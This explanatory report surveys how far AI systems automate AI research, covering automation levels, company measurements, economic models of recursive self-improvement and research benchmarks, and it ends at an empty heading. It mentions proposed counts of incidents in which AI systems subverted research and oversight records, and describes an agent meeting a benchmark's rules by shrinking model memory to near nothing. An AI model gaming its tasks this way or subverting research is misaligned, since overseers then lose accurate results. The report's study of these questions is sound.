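# How close AI systems are to automating AI research: direct tests, company records, delays, parity between developers and small models

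## What automating AI research means and how it is measured

Automating AI research means using AI systems to build better AI systems, with less and less human direction. This work, often shortened to AI R&D, ranges from choosing ideas and writing code to running experiments and judging their results. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, already give much of it to agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor and a terminal. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described how people and agents divide the work in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026. Agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

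Automating AI research attracts attention because it could create a feedback loop, in which a more capable system does more research and that research yields a still more capable system. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. AISI notes that many people reserve the term for full automation, where no human needs to intervene, while others apply it to a loop in which people still take part. It is uncertain how far and how fast the loop will run, and AISI sees reasons for progress to slow down as well as speed up.

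### Making a frontier model

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Developers usually track this stage by its pretraining loss, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. This teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Real training is more complicated than this, and researchers test most changes on small models before using them in a large run.

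The research organisation Epoch AI has broken this work into more than sixty tasks, which its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) groups into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Epoch AI modelled the list on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs that economists use to track automation. O\*NET's own entries are too broad to describe the work of an AI laboratory in much detail.

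An imaginary project shows what each phase involves. A team suspects that more worked proofs in the training text would make a model better at mathematics. Somebody has to decide whether to run this experiment before others that need the same chips. To design it, the team chooses what to compare, perhaps two small models that differ only in their data, and which test would reveal a difference. To build it, the team writes code that collects and filters the proofs. During the run, somebody watches the training and corrects faults as they appear. To analyze the result, the team plots the scores and checks whether the gain is larger than chance would produce. It then communicates the finding in a memo, and somebody has to make a far more expensive decision about whether to use the new data in the next large model.

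The list describes research as people do it now. Epoch AI points out that AI systems might never need to write the memo if they have other ways of sharing results with each other, and that they might make progress without doing anything that resembles human research.

### From assistant to autonomous researcher

Epoch AI also rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the same scale and labels its steps AL0 to AL5, for "automation level".

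| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | All of the work |
| AL1, marginal | Looks things up, brainstorms, polishes text | Work much as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of a task | Drive the task and review everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of a task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
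| AL5, autonomous | Completes the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

The step from AL3 to AL4 changes the human job most. At AL3 a person still makes the choices that come up during a task, while at AL4 the agent makes most of them and the person sees mainly the request and the outcome. According to Anthropic's own figures, which Pistillo and colleagues collect, more than 90% of its AI R&D work was at AL3 or above in August 2026. The share at AL4 was 26%, up from under 1% in February, and no measured part of the work had reached AL5.

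Such ratings depend on judgement, and Epoch AI calls its own "quite subjective". An average can also hide the most important case, in which agents lead every task in one line of research while people take part in most of the company's work.

An AI agent could also be capable of making research decisions without having permission to make them. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what happens next, and they find that deciding is the least automated. People still choose the broad directions and approve expensive or irreversible steps, such as starting a large pretraining run or releasing a model.

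OpenAI set targets of building an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target. OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. This puts the intern around AL3 or AL4, depending on how closely a person directs it. The 2028 researcher would advance both deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. But OpenAI describes it as working "under human supervision", which is closer to AL4 than to AL5. Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's timetable as evidence that companies expect to have no human in the loop by 2027 or 2028,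 but the wording of the target does not support that interpretation.

### Code share, uplift, acceleration and full automation

Public discussion often conflates four things that can differ widely. Code share is the fraction of new code that AI writes. Uplift is how much faster a person or team works with AI than without it. Acceleration is how much faster the models themselves improve compared with a stated earlier rate. Full automation is the condition in which AI does all the research and no human is needed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes that end point as a system able to design and develop its own successor autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet".

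A hypothetical team shows how the first three can differ. Its typical project takes 100 days. The researchers spend 20 days writing code, 30 days choosing, designing, analysing and discussing, and 50 days waiting for training runs to finish. An agent then takes over 90% of the code. Writing the rest and checking the agent's code takes the researchers 6 days instead of 20.

- Code share is 90%.
- Uplift is about 1.4, because 50 days of human work have shrunk to 36.
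- The whole project now takes 86 days, so projects finish about 1.16 times as fast.
- Suppose that half of each year's improvement in the team's models comes from its research findings and half from buying more computing power. The models then improve only about 1.08 times as fast as before. That last figure is the acceleration.

Even an agent that wrote all the code instantly and without error would only cut the project to 80 days. The waiting is a bottleneck, a step that limits the overall pace however fast the other steps become. The researchers could start other projects while they wait, but those projects would need chips as well. Gene Amdahl worked out the same arithmetic for computer processors in 1967, and it is now called Amdahl's law. The law also implies that as the other steps shrink, each further bottleneck a company removes yields a larger gain than the last.

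Code share can mislead even about coding. If the researchers write 1,000 lines a week, as they always did, and an agent adds 9,000 lines that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, the share is again 90% but the researchers have saved no time. For this reason, a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offers the guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive at a 90% share. Code share can also understate an agent's contribution, since an agent that suggested one excellent training method might speed up progress a good deal in very few lines.

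Estimates differ on how much uplift it takes to produce a given acceleration. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress through uplift would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed among its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, whose title refers to an Anthropic model of April 2026, rejects that estimate. It interprets the estimate as requiring people to work about 40 times as fast, and guesses that about 5 times would be enough. Because the two figures are so far apart, even a credible measurement of uplift would leave the acceleration uncertain.

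### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring acceleration requires a capability scale that stays useful for years. Single benchmarks do not last that long, because a test that separates one year's models may be too easy for all of the next year's. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by merging many benchmarks into one score.

The method resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an unknown capability, C. Each benchmark has an unknown difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which expresses how sharply scores on it climb as capability rises. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

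1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a much stronger model should score close to 100%. Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the recorded results. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if a chain of shared tests connects them. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 150.

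Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the 20 points between the anchors represent about 17 months of progress. This rate is a baseline for measuring acceleration. However, developers were also buying far more computing power in those years and already had some help from AI, so the rate does not measure what people achieve unaided. A rate above 14 points a year would show that models are improving faster, but not why.

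The answer also depends on where the analyst divides "before" from "after". *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, gives an example from Anthropic's own ECI estimates. If the break falls at Claude Opus 4.5, the trend goes from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, not quite double. If it falls one model later, at Opus 4.6, the trend goes from 15.7 to 67.4, more than four times as high, because the "after" period then covers about two months.

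Pretraining loss is another measure, and OpenAI and Anthropic both published their loss curves in late 2026. However, this measure does not account for reinforcement learning, and Kaplan says laboratories rarely share such data.

### Direct and indirect evidence

Direct evidence about automation comes from the research work itself. Tests score a model's work on a research task, trials compare people working with and without AI, and company records show what agents did and what resulted.

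Tests tend to cover work that is easy to score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. Epoch AI objects that the benchmarks behind this measure leave out much of the job, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion of success. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing benchmarks deal mainly with software engineering and provide little evidence of how well AI generates research ideas or chooses among them.

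Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to fill the gaps. Some measure ability, such as scored evaluations on AI R&D tasks and randomised trials that compare people with AI. Others would track what happens in practice, through staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, and records of how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions. Company records could also show the number of researchers, the use of computing power, and the capital share of research spending, which should rise if machines replace staff. For oversight, they propose lists of what agents have permission to do, counts of incidents in which AI systems subverted the research process, and later reviews of how well human checks had worked. The metrics work best in combination. For instance, more AI in high-stakes decisions is much more worrying if defects in AI-produced work are also rising. Outsiders could estimate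 headcount and the use of computing power from public sources, but most of the other metrics need data from the companies.

The companies have begun to publish some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs include agent usage, which had reached 5.7 agent workdays for each human workday. The outputs include experiments run, OpenAI's own version of the ECI, and lines of code changed, which are a weak sign of research progress for the reasons above.

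Outsiders can check little of it. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies disclose such figures voluntarily, sporadically and each by its own metrics. Chan and Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that what the public knows about the technology and its risks has come primarily from the companies. METR's researchers were able to study internal data and interview staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put the company's progress on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. But Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

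Outsiders can observe only indirect evidence, such as when new models appear, how far apart rival developers are, and how soon a small model matches a larger predecessor. If AI were speeding up research a great deal, one might expect releases to come faster, a developer with better internal systems to pull ahead of its rivals, and better methods to let ever smaller models match older, larger ones. Other factors also affect all three. A company may hold back a finished model for safety testing, rivals may stay level by learning each other's methods, and a small model may get its skill from distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model.

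## Economic models of how automated research would speed up progress

The simplest model of how automation speeds up research is Amdahl's law. Suppose coding takes 40% of a research cycle, waiting for training runs 30%, and judgement 30%. If agents make the coding ten times faster, research speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.04 + 0.30 + 0.30), or about 1.56. Instant coding would raise that factor only to 1.67.

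The calculation leaves the other 60% of the cycle unchanged, but a real laboratory would reorganise its work. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, point out that people can move to whatever AI cannot yet do. Once AI handles 95% of the tasks, the same staff can put twenty times as much effort into the last 5%. That will not make a single decision twenty times faster, but a team with more time to think may discard bad experiments before running them, and so spend less time waiting. How much this helps depends on how far thought can replace computing power.

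### Labour and computing power

Economists usually describe such a trade-off with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

R = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is the effective amount of research, K is the computing power available for experiments, L is the amount of thinking labour, whether human or AI, and γ is the weight on computing power, between 0 and 1. The elasticity σ measures how readily one input replaces the other. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of chips, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of computing power to labour by σ%. The exponent ρ is determined by σ. At σ = 1, ρ would be zero, and the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

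When σ is below 1, labour and computing power are complements, so adding labour raises output only up to a limit set by the amount of computing power. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and adding labour alone can raise output without limit. The table shows the difference for a γ of 0.6, with computing power held fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Research output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
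|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.56 times | 1.66 times | 1.67 times |
| 1 (borderline) | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | None |
| 2 (substitutes) | 3.5 times | 21 times | None |

The first row reproduces the bottleneck calculation because the formula reduces to 1 / (0.6/K + 0.4/L) at σ = 0.5. That calculation is therefore a fairly pessimistic case of the model.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. That response implies a σ of 2.58, which would make computing power and researchers strong substitutes. However, the experiments that matter may be those close in size to the largest current models, and these have become more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing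 power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither number deserves much weight. The data cover only 27 company-years, the headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was a third of training computing power for every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing power that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not distort the estimates if the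 true ratio had stayed constant, but the study has no data on whether it did.

The first estimate is also sensitive to how computing power is priced. When Whitfill and Wu changed their pricing method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they wrote with seven other economists, describes the pair's findings as "inconclusive".

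### The feedback condition

In the formula above, labour comes from outside. If AI does the research, better software supplies more labour, and that labour improves the software again. Most models of this loop, including the one behind the AI Futures Project's forecasts, adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of software improvement = θ × R^λ × A^φ

A is the quality of the software, usually its algorithmic efficiency, or the capability obtained from a given amount of computation. R is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work, since ten teams working at once achieve less than ten times as much as one. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, because researchers find the easy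 ideas first.

The condition for progress to accelerate on its own follows in four steps.

1. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, θ × R^λ / A^(1−φ). More effort raises it and past progress lowers it.
2. Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets twice as many AI researchers run on those chips, so R doubles whenever A doubles.
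3. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ through extra effort and divides it by 2^(1−φ) through harder ideas.
4. The growth rate keeps rising if λ is larger than 1 − φ. In other words, the returns parameter r = λ / (1 − φ) must exceed 1.

Step 2 fails if computing power and labour are complements, because R then has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu show that progress could then accelerate only if φ were above 1. In that case, human researchers alone would already have been enough to set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

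r is the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of the total research effort spent on it. Eth and Davidson illustrate it with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can run two copies, which together write two papers a month. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, r is about 0.6. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, r is about 1.7 and the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, although physical limits would intervene first.

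An r below 1 still allows rapid progress for a while. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would then improve about thirtyfold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to the current pace of software and hardware progress combined. In the separate model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can also be fast without being self-amplifying, and a system can cross the threshold for self-amplification before any acceleration is visible. If developers share their improvements, the whole field can cross that threshold even if no single company has.

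### Estimates of the returns parameter

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the work by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson report an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates are 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard class of logic problems. Eth and Davidson then raise the figures by up to a factor of two for improvements made after training, and perhaps by another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency figures miss, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. Because computing power was growing throughout the period, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which it stays fixed. They put the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration after full automation at 30% to 60%, if hardware stays constant and people do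 not intervene. Much of this result comes from the adjustments, which are judgements rather than measurements.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, with people still taking part. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

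They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. For the third quantity, they use the ECI, where doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Progress would continue at the same rate if those 4.5 points doubled research effort, or raised it by about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues compare that with the reported speedup over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast with AI by the spring of 2026. Even if that figure is accurate, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, so doubling efficiency would raise research effort by about half instead of doubling it. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be strengthening.

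Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who presented the model in a July note for METR (2026), think the staff overestimated their gains. Labour is also only one input to research. Both points suggest that the 9% is too high. But it is an average over more than a year, and the recent figure could be higher. If staff went from twice to four times their old speed within the last four of those points, the recent figure would be 17%, above the 15% threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold in their formula to about 7%. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

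Any such acceleration could also be brief. AI may help most with the parts of the software where results are easy to check, and some of those have little room left to improve. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues add that progress could speed up on tasks useful for AI research while broader abilities lag behind.

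### When more copies are not enough

Step 2 assumes that more AI researchers can substitute for better ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that on this logic some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks without increasing the total supply of AI labour. A self-sustaining acceleration needs returns above 1 on both.

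Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). The capability estimate is based on METR's time horizon. If the hours of work in AI research are spread across short and long tasks as they are in METR's test suite, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. That is a strong assumption, because METR's tasks leave out much of research.

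Tadepalli then drew the inputs 200,000 times at random from their plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an acceleration. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it cannot be used to address the objection that Whitfill and Wu tried to test.

### Fixed computing power and the slow corporations

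The objection is that rapidly growing computing power may explain much of the past improvement in software. More chips allowed more experiments, and each new scale may have made new discoveries easy. Some algorithmic improvements also help mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues show that in an extreme version of this case, even much better algorithms would achieve little until computing power caught up.

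Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can often predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for instance, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Abundant AI labour could also catch bugs before a run starts and stop it as soon as it has served its purpose. If chips became scarce relative to labour, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

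*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses three imaginary companies to address the dispute, each with total computing power equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | A leading AI company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |

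AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they can do 50 years of work in a calendar year. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in its week, despite all its chips. The post estimates that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. It argues that if having fewer, slower researchers reduces progress this much, having more, faster ones should increase it by a comparable amount. On this basis, it estimates that AutomatedCorp would make algorithmic progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of about 20 times.

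Cutting a company's research labour may slow progress much more than adding labour would speed it up. A farm that loses most of its water loses most of its wheat, but a farm with a hundred times the water it needs gains almost nothing, and today's companies may already have about as much labour as their chips can use. The post answers that AI research has kept advancing while its computing power grew more than ten-million-fold since 2012, which gives no sign that progress depends on a narrow ideal ratio of labour to computing power. One commenter objects that the number of near-frontier experiments did not grow in the same way, and doubts that anybody could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, from 2019. A reply defending the post suggests that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. That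 model would use about a thousandfold less training computation, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress.

So the argument again depends on which of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is used, the one based on raw computing power or the one based on near-frontier experiments. Anyone who expects a small speed-up needs to explain why today's mix of people and chips happens to be close to the limit. The thought experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt that the speed-up would be small, although its figures of 10 and 20 are intuitions.

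### Parallel work and training time

Doubling the number of researchers helps only if they can do different useful things at the same time. Standard models account for some duplication with the parameter λ, but they still imply that enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. In AI research, too, many computations have to wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would need to avoid repeating each other's work.

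Trammell's model includes a ceiling on how much effort researchers can usefully apply at once. Better tools for dividing and combining work raise that ceiling. If the ceiling rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual condition on r still holds. If it rises more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology itself, the explosion comes later. If it rises no faster than the technology, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep increasing.

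AI systems have some advantages over human researchers. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of training, so Trammell thinks the change from human to machine research could bring a large one-time gain. AI systems can also become better at research as well as more numerous. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, to see when extra agents stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues report a preliminary METR result on that task. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while human contributors continued to find more. The result comes from a single agent run, so it is weak evidence about large, well-organised groups.

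Training time is another obstacle, since a frontier model can take months to train however quickly its designers work. Eth and Davidson argue that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, any number fits into eight months. But developers can't use the same efficiency gains to train better models, and Davidson estimates that retraining could make progress from full automation to superhuman AI take up to three times as long.

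These arguments mostly hold the number of chips fixed to isolate the effect of software, but companies keep buying more. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add an economic loop in which higher output pays for further research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity (growth without limit in finite time) within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough, which is another rate that has to be estimated from data.

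### The measurements that matter

Tadepalli calculated that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. Acceleration became self-sustaining in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

In its note, METR is instead most uncertain about how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress. The two rankings differ partly because Tadepalli derives the effect of capability from time horizons and does not use the random draws to test that derivation.

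The equations do not determine either value, and the companies hold much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. They suggest that a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A much cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

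## Tests on research tasks with a defined score

A scored test gives an agent a research problem, a fixed amount of time and computing power, and a program that grades the result. Automatic grading lets researchers repeat a task many times and compare models released years apart. Such tests provide much of the public evidence on how well AI systems do research, including the time horizons that Tadepalli used to estimate the returns to capability.

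### One task from start to finish

PostTrainBench measures how well an agent can post-train a language model on its own. Post-training is the work that follows pretraining and turns the model into an assistant, and every developer of language models has to do it.

In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran the test with several agents. Each run starts with a small model that has had only pretraining, such as Qwen3-4B. The agent has a command line, one GPU (the type of chip developers use to train models) and ten hours to raise the model's score on one benchmark, such as GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The agent can look for training examples or write its own, train the model, check the result and try again. When the time is up, the benchmark's scoring program tests the resulting model. Four starting models and seven benchmarks make 28 runs.

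The final score is a weighted average, in which the weight of each benchmark is proportional to

1 / (score after human post-training − score before post-training)

If human developers gained 50 points on one benchmark and only 10 on another, a point on the second counts five times as much.

The human baseline is the version of each model that its developer released after post-training. Those versions average 51.1, compared with 7.5 for the models before post-training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, working through the company's coding tool Codex, reached 23.2, a gain 36% as large as the human developers achieved.

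Both the developers and the agent had advantages in this comparison. The developers could take much longer than ten hours and use many more chips. However, they were building one general-purpose assistant, while the agent could train a separate model for each benchmark and knew which benchmark would be used to test it.

The agents also made mundane errors, such as putting training examples in the wrong format, so that the training program crashed or the model learned from faulty text. Yu and colleagues therefore built AutoTrainess, a set of procedures and scripts for preparing data, training, testing and keeping records. With it, GPT-5.4 scored 26.9, or 45% of the human improvement. Even then, in one set of runs the agent went from training to testing 111 times and kept only seven improvements.

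The extra points come from human experience that Yu and colleagues wrote into the procedures, so they are weak evidence that a model could do without people. A harness, or scaffold, is the software that surrounds a model and lets it act as an agent. A test score always measures the model and the harness together.

### RE-Bench and later tests

METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, is the best-known comparison of agents and people on equal time budgets. It has seven tasks, such as making chip code run faster and using small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger training run. METR scored each attempt on a scale where the starting code is 0 and an expert's reference solution is 1. It recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts.

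With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high. The agents could write and test code very quickly, but extra time helped them less than it helped people.

METR has since moved RE-Bench tasks into the larger suite it uses to measure time horizons, and newer tests have replaced RE-Bench as measures of progress. *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 survey by Jack Clark, collects scores from four of them. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which built one of the four tests and many of the models tested.

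| Test | The agent's task | Starting point | Later score | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench (hardest tasks) | Rerun the code behind a published paper and answer questions about the output | 21.5% (GPT-4o, September 2024) | 95.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) | No human score |
| MLE-bench | Enter 75 past machine-learning competitions | 16.9% (o1, October 2024) | 64.4% (Gemini 3, February 2026) | Medal thresholds set by human entrants |
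| PostTrainBench | Post-train small language models | 7.5% before any post-training | 25% to 28% (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, April 2026) | 51% |
| Anthropic's training-speed task | Make a small language model train faster on an ordinary processor | 2.9 times faster (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | 52 times faster (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) | 4 times faster in 4 to 8 hours |

CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can get somebody else's research code to run, shows the clearest change. Within 15 months, agents went from usually failing to almost always succeeding, and one of the benchmark's creators declared it solved. Running other people's code is a common and tedious part of a researcher's job, but the tasks have known answers because somebody has already done the research.

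MLE-bench gives the agent more choice. The agent has to pick a method and tune it, although the competition organisers have already chosen the question, prepared the data and defined what counts as a good answer. The agent's score is the percentage of competitions in which it would have won at least a bronze medal against the original entrants.

On Anthropic's task, the model achieved a speed-up of 52 times. Anthropic expects a person to reach 4 times in 4 to 8 hours, but a person with more time might go well beyond that, so the result does not show that the model is 13 times as good as a researcher. The speed-up also depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and some of the code in a large training run leaves little room for improvement. The trend is more informative than the human comparison, because the task stayed the same while the speed-up grew eighteenfold in 11 months.

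PostTrainBench is the one test in the table where agents were still far behind people. Clark puts their gains at about half the gains from human post-training. Measured from the starting score of 7.5, the table's figures give 40% to 47% of the human gain.

### Searching for better training methods

In all four of those tests, people already knew how to do the task well. Some newer experiments let agents look for methods that could be useful to researchers. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, start each agent with a working program that trains a language model of 50 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The agent then tries to improve one of nine kinds of efficiency. In one of the nine tasks, it looks for the smallest model that meets three conditions:

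- prediction error below 1.05 bits per byte
- no more than 239.1 million operations of training computation per token (a word or part of a word)
- no more than 44 gibibytes of memory during training

Bits per byte is a form of the loss that developers track in pretraining, so lower is better. The limit is slightly higher than the original program's error, to give the agent room to change the model's structure. Each candidate trains for up to ten minutes on one GPU, and the agent can run 100 experiments.

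The best system built on Claude Opus 5 reduced the model from 50.3 million parameters to 13.2 million, and the best built on GPT-6 Astra reduced it to 15.3 million. Chen and colleagues also ran a conventional search algorithm, which contains no language model and can only adjust settings from a fixed list, and it reduced the model to 26.4 million. Adjusting settings therefore accounts for a large part of the improvement, and the agents' changes to the program itself roughly halved the model again. One change was to pass the text through the same layer several times, with a different scaling factor on each pass. Other researchers had recently published a very similar idea.

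An agent can also satisfy the rules in a way that few developers would want. On another of the nine tasks, one system cut the memory the model needs for each request from 33,790 kibibytes to 1. A model with so little memory can retain almost nothing of a long text. The quality limit may allow this because average prediction error depends heavily on the last few words the model has read.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the discoveries were useful beyond the ten-minute runs. They gave the collected ideas to a new search for the most accurate model and trained the resulting model for an hour. Its error fell from 0.9295 to 0.9112 bits per byte, about 2%, at nearly the same model size. This is modest evidence that agents can find improvements that build on one another. It does not show that the ideas would help a frontier model, which trains for months at a far larger scale.

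Results depended heavily on the harness. AutoScientists, which coordinates a team of agents, ranked first when running Opus 5 but fell far behind the leader when running GPT-6 Astra. A much simpler harness, which tries one change at a time and keeps whatever helps, came second with both models. A company could therefore noticeably raise its agents' research output by finding a harness that suits its current model, without training a new one.

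Anthropic has tried a similar approach on alignment research. According to Clark, a researcher gave each agent in a team a direction to explore. The agents then worked on their own to beat a human-designed method for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check. They succeeded, but only at a small scale, and their techniques did not carry over to a production model. Alignment research often has no agreed measure of success, so choosing a problem with a score was an important human contribution.

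### Optimizers and researchers

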